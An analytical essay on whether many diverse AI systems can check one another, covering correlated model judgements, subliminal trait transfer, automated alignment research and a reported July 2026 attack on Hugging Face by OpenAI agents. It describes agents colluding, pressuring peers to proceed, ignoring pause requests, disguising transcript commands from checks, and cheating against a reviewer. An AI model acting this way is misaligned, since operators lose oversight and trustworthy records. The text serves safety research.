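Correlated judgements can do harm even when every system works as intended. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, an applicant would have about a 0.3 per cent chance (0.75²⁰) of being rejected by all 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 per cent of applicants got no interview.

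Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error. Still, no firm set out to exclude anyone from the entire market, and an inspector who examined one firm's model at a time would not notice the exclusion.

Using a wider mix of models, the obvious remedy, can mean using less accurate ones. In a related simulation, firms were most successful at hiring the best applicants when they used recent models from several companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

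### Traits that pass through training data

One model can also acquire characteristics from another through data that appears unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, for example, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on the result. The student often named the owl as its favourite animal. They concluded that the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model, the model from which a developer starts further training.

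This matters for checking because a developer may well build its agents and their monitors from the same base model and train one model on another's outputs. A bias could then reach the monitor through data that a human reviewer would consider harmless. Drexler's limits on communication would have to cover training data as well as messages.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing power by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student model mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without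 them, compared with 9 per cent before training.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the word "artifact". They trained student models on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when they trained all the student's weights. But full training also passed on the preference when they used far more data. They found that several common ways of restricting how much a model changes in training strengthened the transfer, so a developer cannot assume that such restrictions make fine-tuning safer.

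The requirement for a shared base also looks less strict than it did. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in known ways, such as starting weights or the order of training data. They counted the training runs in which a student's preference for the chosen animal rose above that of every control.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
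|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for Pythia models, and the last is for transfer between Pythia and another family, OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. Together these results suggest that number sequences transfer a hidden preference strongly between closely related models and weakly, if at all, between unrelated ones.

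That is fairly good news for a company that checks its model with a rival's, but ordinary text can pass more between models than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which preferences passed from one model family to another through filtered answers to everyday questions. Those answers still contained faint traces of the preference. A developer that distils another company's model trains on this kind of text, often in enormous quantities.

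Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and a hidden preference for cats is very different from a disposition to deceive people. Other researchers have found that models sometimes act to protect other models from shutdown.

### What the agents of July 2026 show

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July colluded, in that they cooperated against the purposes of the people running them. How much this counts against Drexler's argument depends on how diverse the agents were. They ran on OpenAI's internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Sol agents played a smaller part, but OpenAI reports that they also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset.

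Copies of two models from one developer are not the diverse peers that Drexler's argument requires. Nearly every condition that he thinks encourages collusion was present:

| What makes collusion easier, according to Drexler | The agents in July |
|---|---|
| Similar systems | Two models from one developer, all taking the same test |
| Free communication | A shared message board |
| Repeated dealings and visible actions | More than 70,000 messages and files in about five days |
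| A scheme that survives refusals | Hundreds of agents could attack without the rest |
| Few systems | Absent, since about 1,200 agents used the board |

The episode is therefore weak evidence about what diverse critics would do, but much better evidence about how hard it is to limit communication, because the agents built the channel themselves. OpenAI thinks this behaviour started as a side effect of training agents to work together. Drexler wrote that designers could readily implement the conditions that disrupt collusion, but OpenAI could not keep communication limited, at least with the sandboxes it had at the time.

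Agents also cooperated despite having separate goals. Each had its own task and score, but METR found that some ran experiments that risked failing their task to learn something useful to the others. One agent did much of the coordinating. It appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take these risks. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although agents recognised that it was out of scope. METR's explanation is that the agents believed the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

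In the earlier example, each of ten critics had a 90 per cent chance of joining the deception, but because they decided independently, it was still exposed about two times in three. These agents did not decide independently, because they read one another's messages. When one of them stopped to consider whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. A critic with the same weakness might be easy to talk out of an objection, which is a good reason to prevent the systems under review from replying to it.

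Although the agents cooperated, they got in the way of one another's work and sometimes ignored requests to pause. Evidently, collusion can do a lot of damage without the flawless coordination that people imagine among superintelligent machines.

Nobody had assigned any of these agents to monitor the others, so we do not know whether a critic among them would have raised the alarm. The agents wrongly expected an automated check on how they had got their answers, and they prepared for it by developing ways to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found that this had worked at least once in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning. Even an honest critic would need records that the system under review cannot alter.

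### How much diversity developers supply

A company could set up a better check than any OpenAI had that July. For example, it could use another developer's model as the monitor and prevent the agents from writing to it or changing the records it sees. How much this would help depends on how different the leading developers' models are.

There are good reasons to expect AI systems to be similar. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and the methods that spread capability can also spread weaknesses. A company that catches up by distilling Claude produces another capable system, but that system may not be an independent checker. This complicates Drexler's argument, which relies on diffusion to produce many systems of similar ability and on diversity to keep them from failing together.

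Besides differences between companies, Drexler relies on designers giving systems different information and different jobs, which they can do even when the systems share a base. Designers can also restart a copy from a saved state, change its circumstances and see whether its answer changes, which nobody can do to a human conspirator. In the 2022 discussion, he accepted that for some purposes people should treat several copies as a single source of information. These design methods seem more promising against collusion than against shared ignorance. A copy told to criticise a plan will look for different things, but it may still be unable to see a flaw that the original missed.

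On present evidence, two frontier models from different developers are partly independent checkers, while two copies of one model are barely independent. Partial independence is still useful. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second checker in the earlier example catches nearly half of the flaws the first one misses. But multiplying the two miss rates, which gives 1 per cent, would understate the share of flaws that get past both.

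A company could measure the correlation between two checkers' misses by planting known flaws. If each checker misses 50 of 500 flaws and their misses are independent, both should miss about 5 of the same flaws. If both miss 28 of the same flaws, the correlation is about 0.5. The planted flaws would have to resemble the ones the company fears, including some that a capable model had tried to hide. To test for collusion too, the company would have to give the checkers an incentive not to report flaws.

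## What many capable systems offer safety research, and what they cost

Capable AI systems can help people make AI safer by checking one another. Developers can also learn from each system's failures and use one system to improve another, and outsiders can study any model whose weights they can download. But criminals can misuse many of these systems, and somebody has to oversee each new one.

### Small failures before large ones

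In section 35 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that large failures usually follow smaller ones of the same kind, as when small aircraft crashed before large ones. He expects the developers of very advanced AI to have worked with several generations of similar but weaker systems, so they should know roughly what kinds of surprises to expect, even if they can't predict every one.

The order of events in the attack on Hugging Face fits this, because OpenAI's agents had begun to misuse its package service two months earlier. The attack gives much less support to the idea that developers will learn from such warnings. Drexler predicted that they would study unexpected failures, avoid them or tolerate them, but would not ignore them. OpenAI's staff noticed several of the warnings but restarted the tests in July. A developer can therefore do what Drexler predicted and still learn very little.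 The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not make up for this, because it did not cover the earlier incidents from training.

Companies can also learn from one another's failures if they hear about them in time. In separate tests, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each broke into a real organisation whose name resembled that of its fictional target. A quick warning after the first case might have prevented the second.

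Both companies involved in the July attack changed their defences afterwards. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and monitors. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack should be independent of one another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the two routes by which a malicious dataset had run code on its servers. The intruder had moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day.

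SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the lasting lessons as older than the headlines: isolating anything that runs code, and watching the credentials that let an intruder go further. If that is right, the companies could have learned from the small failures other people had been having for years.

Drexler's argument also requires enough time between the small failure and the large one. OpenAI had two months. If software became twice as good every month, as in Forethought's fastest case, it would be four times as good after that time. Drexler acknowledges that change could be faster than ever before if computers are already powerful enough to run superhuman AI when the right software arrives.

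Deliberate deception is the hardest case, because a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed gives no warning. Weaker systems may still reveal their deception. In July, investigators found that some agents had developed ways to disguise the commands they ran. Developers can now study that behaviour while it is still fairly clumsy.

### Using an untrusted system to build a safer one

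Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, considers a worrying situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands what they contain, and companies will use them anyway. He thinks developers could use these untrusted systems to make safer ones, and he returned to the idea in section 30 of the 2019 report. (His "distillation" does not mean training one model on another's answers. It means shrinking a system to the shortest program that can still learn.)

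The plan relies on one operation, which such systems could perform by assumption:

Improve(*A*, *B*, *m*) → *C*

System *A* rewrites system *B* to produce system *C*, which does better on some measure *m*. If *m* is performance, the result is a more intelligent system, and repeating the operation could lead to runaway improvement. Drexler would choose size instead, so *A* would have to make *C* as small as possible while keeping it able to learn a wide range of tasks when taught.

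A very small learner would have to leave out most facts. Infants are born knowing no words but can learn any language, and nobody could work out the vocabulary of Chinese from general principles. A detailed plan to act in the outside world also requires facts about that world. These facts take up space and do not help the system learn, so Drexler expects the compression to remove them.

Developers would then teach each copy of the learner one subject, such as aircraft design, and control what information it received. They could compress each specialist again to remove whatever its job does not require, and restart it from a saved state after every task so that it gathered no further knowledge. They would then combine specialists into larger systems, in which one specialist would translate between the others and the users. In the 2019 version, different systems compete to produce the smallest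 learner.

This assumes that compression can leave out harmful content. Drexler considers the objection that a hostile system might hide a plan inside structures the learner needs. He replies that the process could replace those structures with new, compact ones that do the same job, without anyone having to understand the needlessly complicated ones it discards.

This reply works better against long plans than short ones. Suppose the learner takes up 10 megabytes. A harmful rule 100 words long would take up about 600 bytes, or 0.006 per cent of the total. The rule could survive unless compression brought the learner within 600 bytes of the smallest possible size, and Drexler claims only that the result would be the smallest the first system could build. Competition helps, because an honest rival equally good at compression would win by 600 bytes. But a dishonest system that compressed slightly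 better could still win.

Removing facts also does not remove the ability to plan. Drexler includes strategic planning among the tasks the learner might have to master. He acknowledges that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum, and that people could combine specialists into a system with few effective limits. He also assumes that developers can begin before any system is working against them, if necessary by returning to an earlier saved version.

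Language models have developed in nearly the opposite direction. Pre-training fills a model with facts, and much of its ability to learn new tasks seems to depend on those facts. Controlling what a specialist learns may also be harder than Drexler expected, because in experiments on subliminal learning, traits passed between models through data that looked harmless.

### AI systems that repair other models

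Developers have begun to try something less ambitious, using AI agents to look for ways to make other models behave as people intend. Anthropic's reason, given in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), is that safety research has to keep up if models help to build their successors. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people on one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

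Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of failure to fix in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, privacy breaches and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result for the others to see. The agents were not allowed to use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

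A separate program scored each method on three to five public benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when the shares are uneven. Shares of 80, 80 and 10 per cent, for example, average 57 per cent but have a geometric mean of 40 per cent. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

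The agents improved all ten behaviours. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and when the researchers repeated the training on models up to 4.7 times as large. The repaired models did better on almost every failure in conversations run by Petri, an open-source tool designed to provoke bad behaviour.

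For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and it took the agents 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the two groups worked under very different conditions:

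| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods behind each best result | 30 ideas in all |
| Chance to see a score and improve the method | After every attempt | None |
| Cost per hour | About $4 for each agent, before the cost of training | $150 for each person |

The best of 150 attempts also owes something to luck. If all the methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would still be roughly 8 points above the average. One of Anthropic's comparisons makes the gap between agents and people look larger, because it sets the agents' 85 per cent on deception against an average of 20 per cent for six people. Anthropic also says the best AI method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at around 60 to 70 per cent.

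Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Thirty runs that started from human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests the agents gained more from trying many methods and seeing the scores than from their starting point, though all of them had read the published human research.

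The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the cheating monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because the model still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its written reasoning.

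In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It closed 65 per cent of the gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent, but Anthropic's full training has to deal with far more than these ten failures. Using a weaker model to fix a stronger one would matter most if people had to rely on today's models to make their successors safe. The evidence that this works is weaker, though, because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same Petri score that the researchers used to judge it.

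This kind of research needs a benchmark, so it can't yet help with failures that nobody has learned to measure. It also needs quick results, and half an hour of training and a short test would probably not reveal behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents in July, which organised themselves over several days. Chen and colleagues worry that, for this reason, safety may improve more slowly than capability. They did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a large part of how developers now train agents.

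### What open weights allow

Outsiders can repeat much of this work, because Anthropic published the code and the five developers of the target models had released the models' weights. Anyone repeating it would still have to pay for a capable agent to do the research.

Some of the methods require access to a model's inner workings. To make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safeguards, the agents edited the internal activity associated with refusals. To reduce sycophancy, they adjusted a model's internal activity while the model wrote answers, then trained the model on those answers. A customer who can only send questions to a closed model and read the replies cannot do either.

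For their 2026 study of subliminal learning, Tang, Anand and Paulo also had to know which models shared starting weights and which had seen their training data in the same order. Many open-weight models are released without these details, so the weights alone are often not enough to find out where a trait came from.

The models outsiders can study in this way also tend to be small. Chen and colleagues mainly targeted models with about 2 to 7 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. They got good results on all ten failures together in open models with 32 and 72 billion weights, but this took 12 agents working for a week on each model.

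### Testing another developer's models

Developers can learn about each other's closed models by testing them. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models for the tests. OpenAI (2025) said such exchanges help ensure that each company's models face new and challenging situations.

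*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user in long simulated conversations. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

None of the models was "egregiously misaligned", but all of them behaved worryingly in some simulations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with crimes, and every model except OpenAI's o3 was sycophantic to some degree. On most tests, o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's best public models. Models tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them, so a judge built on Claude may have been biased towards Claude. That makes its high marks for o3 more convincing.

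Anthropic's researchers had limited access. They could not use tests that required the models' private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro because it did not work with their tools. They started the conversations from 250 fairly arbitrary prompts, so only clear differences between models mean much. By the time the two companies published their results in late August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

A bigger problem is that each company tested only models the other had released. An internal model drove most of the July 2026 attack, and an exchange like this one would not have included that model. Embedded evaluators could test internal models if companies gave them enough access.

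The exercise also gave an early sign of a problem Hugging Face later ran into. Models rarely refused harmless requests, but the ones they did refuse were often for ordinary cybersecurity work.

### An open model in the defence of Hugging Face

In July 2026, language models that sort through Hugging Face's security alerts first detected the intrusion. Staff then investigated it with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because safeguards had blocked the closed models they tried first. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those closed models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

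Agents using GLM-5.2 reconstructed the order of events, identified the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, no attack data or credentials left the company.

GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models, and the attackers included a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to help people understand the attack, probably because reading the record of an attack is easier than carrying one out. This is encouraging for defenders, who may often have weaker AI than the attacker. But the help came after the agents had got in, and it did not stop them from taking credentials and private code.

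*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he is hardly neutral. Hugging Face is more cautious in its own disclosure. It advises defenders to check a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack, and says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

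### Removable safeguards and other costs

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests. This made it useful to Hugging Face, and could make it useful to a criminal. Even when a developer trains an open model to refuse such requests, people who download it can train the refusals away, using the same access that let Chen and colleagues' agents strengthen a model's safeguards. Repairing an open model can therefore protect users who want it to behave well, but it offers little protection against people who want to misuse it.

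Criminals already use AI agents. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in July 2026, but does not say which model the attackers used. Keeping weights closed does not prevent every attack by AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models whose developer had turned off many of the safeguards.

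Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Amodei considers open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He doubts that open access always helps defenders more than attackers, and wants rigorous testing before release to determine whether a model raises the risk. Since people who download a model can remove its safeguards, testers would have to measure what it can do without them.

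More developers also means more to oversee. If *n* developers all test one another's models, they need *n*(*n* − 1) sets of tests, which is 2 for two developers and 90 for ten. A shared evaluator such as UK AISI needs only one set for each developer, but it can test only the models it knows about and can access. Drexler expected safety researchers to be advising "(responsible) AI developers". The qualifier "responsible" matters more as the number of developers grows, because a careless developer may not want the advice.

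Findings about one model may also not hold for another. Bowman and colleagues found that o3 and GPT-4.1 behaved very differently, although both came from OpenAI. A method that reduces deception in Google's model might therefore do little for Meta's. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues developed the fix for each failure on one small model and then tried it on a larger one. Researchers could test how well such fixes transfer by applying each winning method, unchanged, to all five of the small models. If the methods worked on most of them, one developer's safety research could help many others. Otherwise, researchers would have to repeat much of the work for each new developer.
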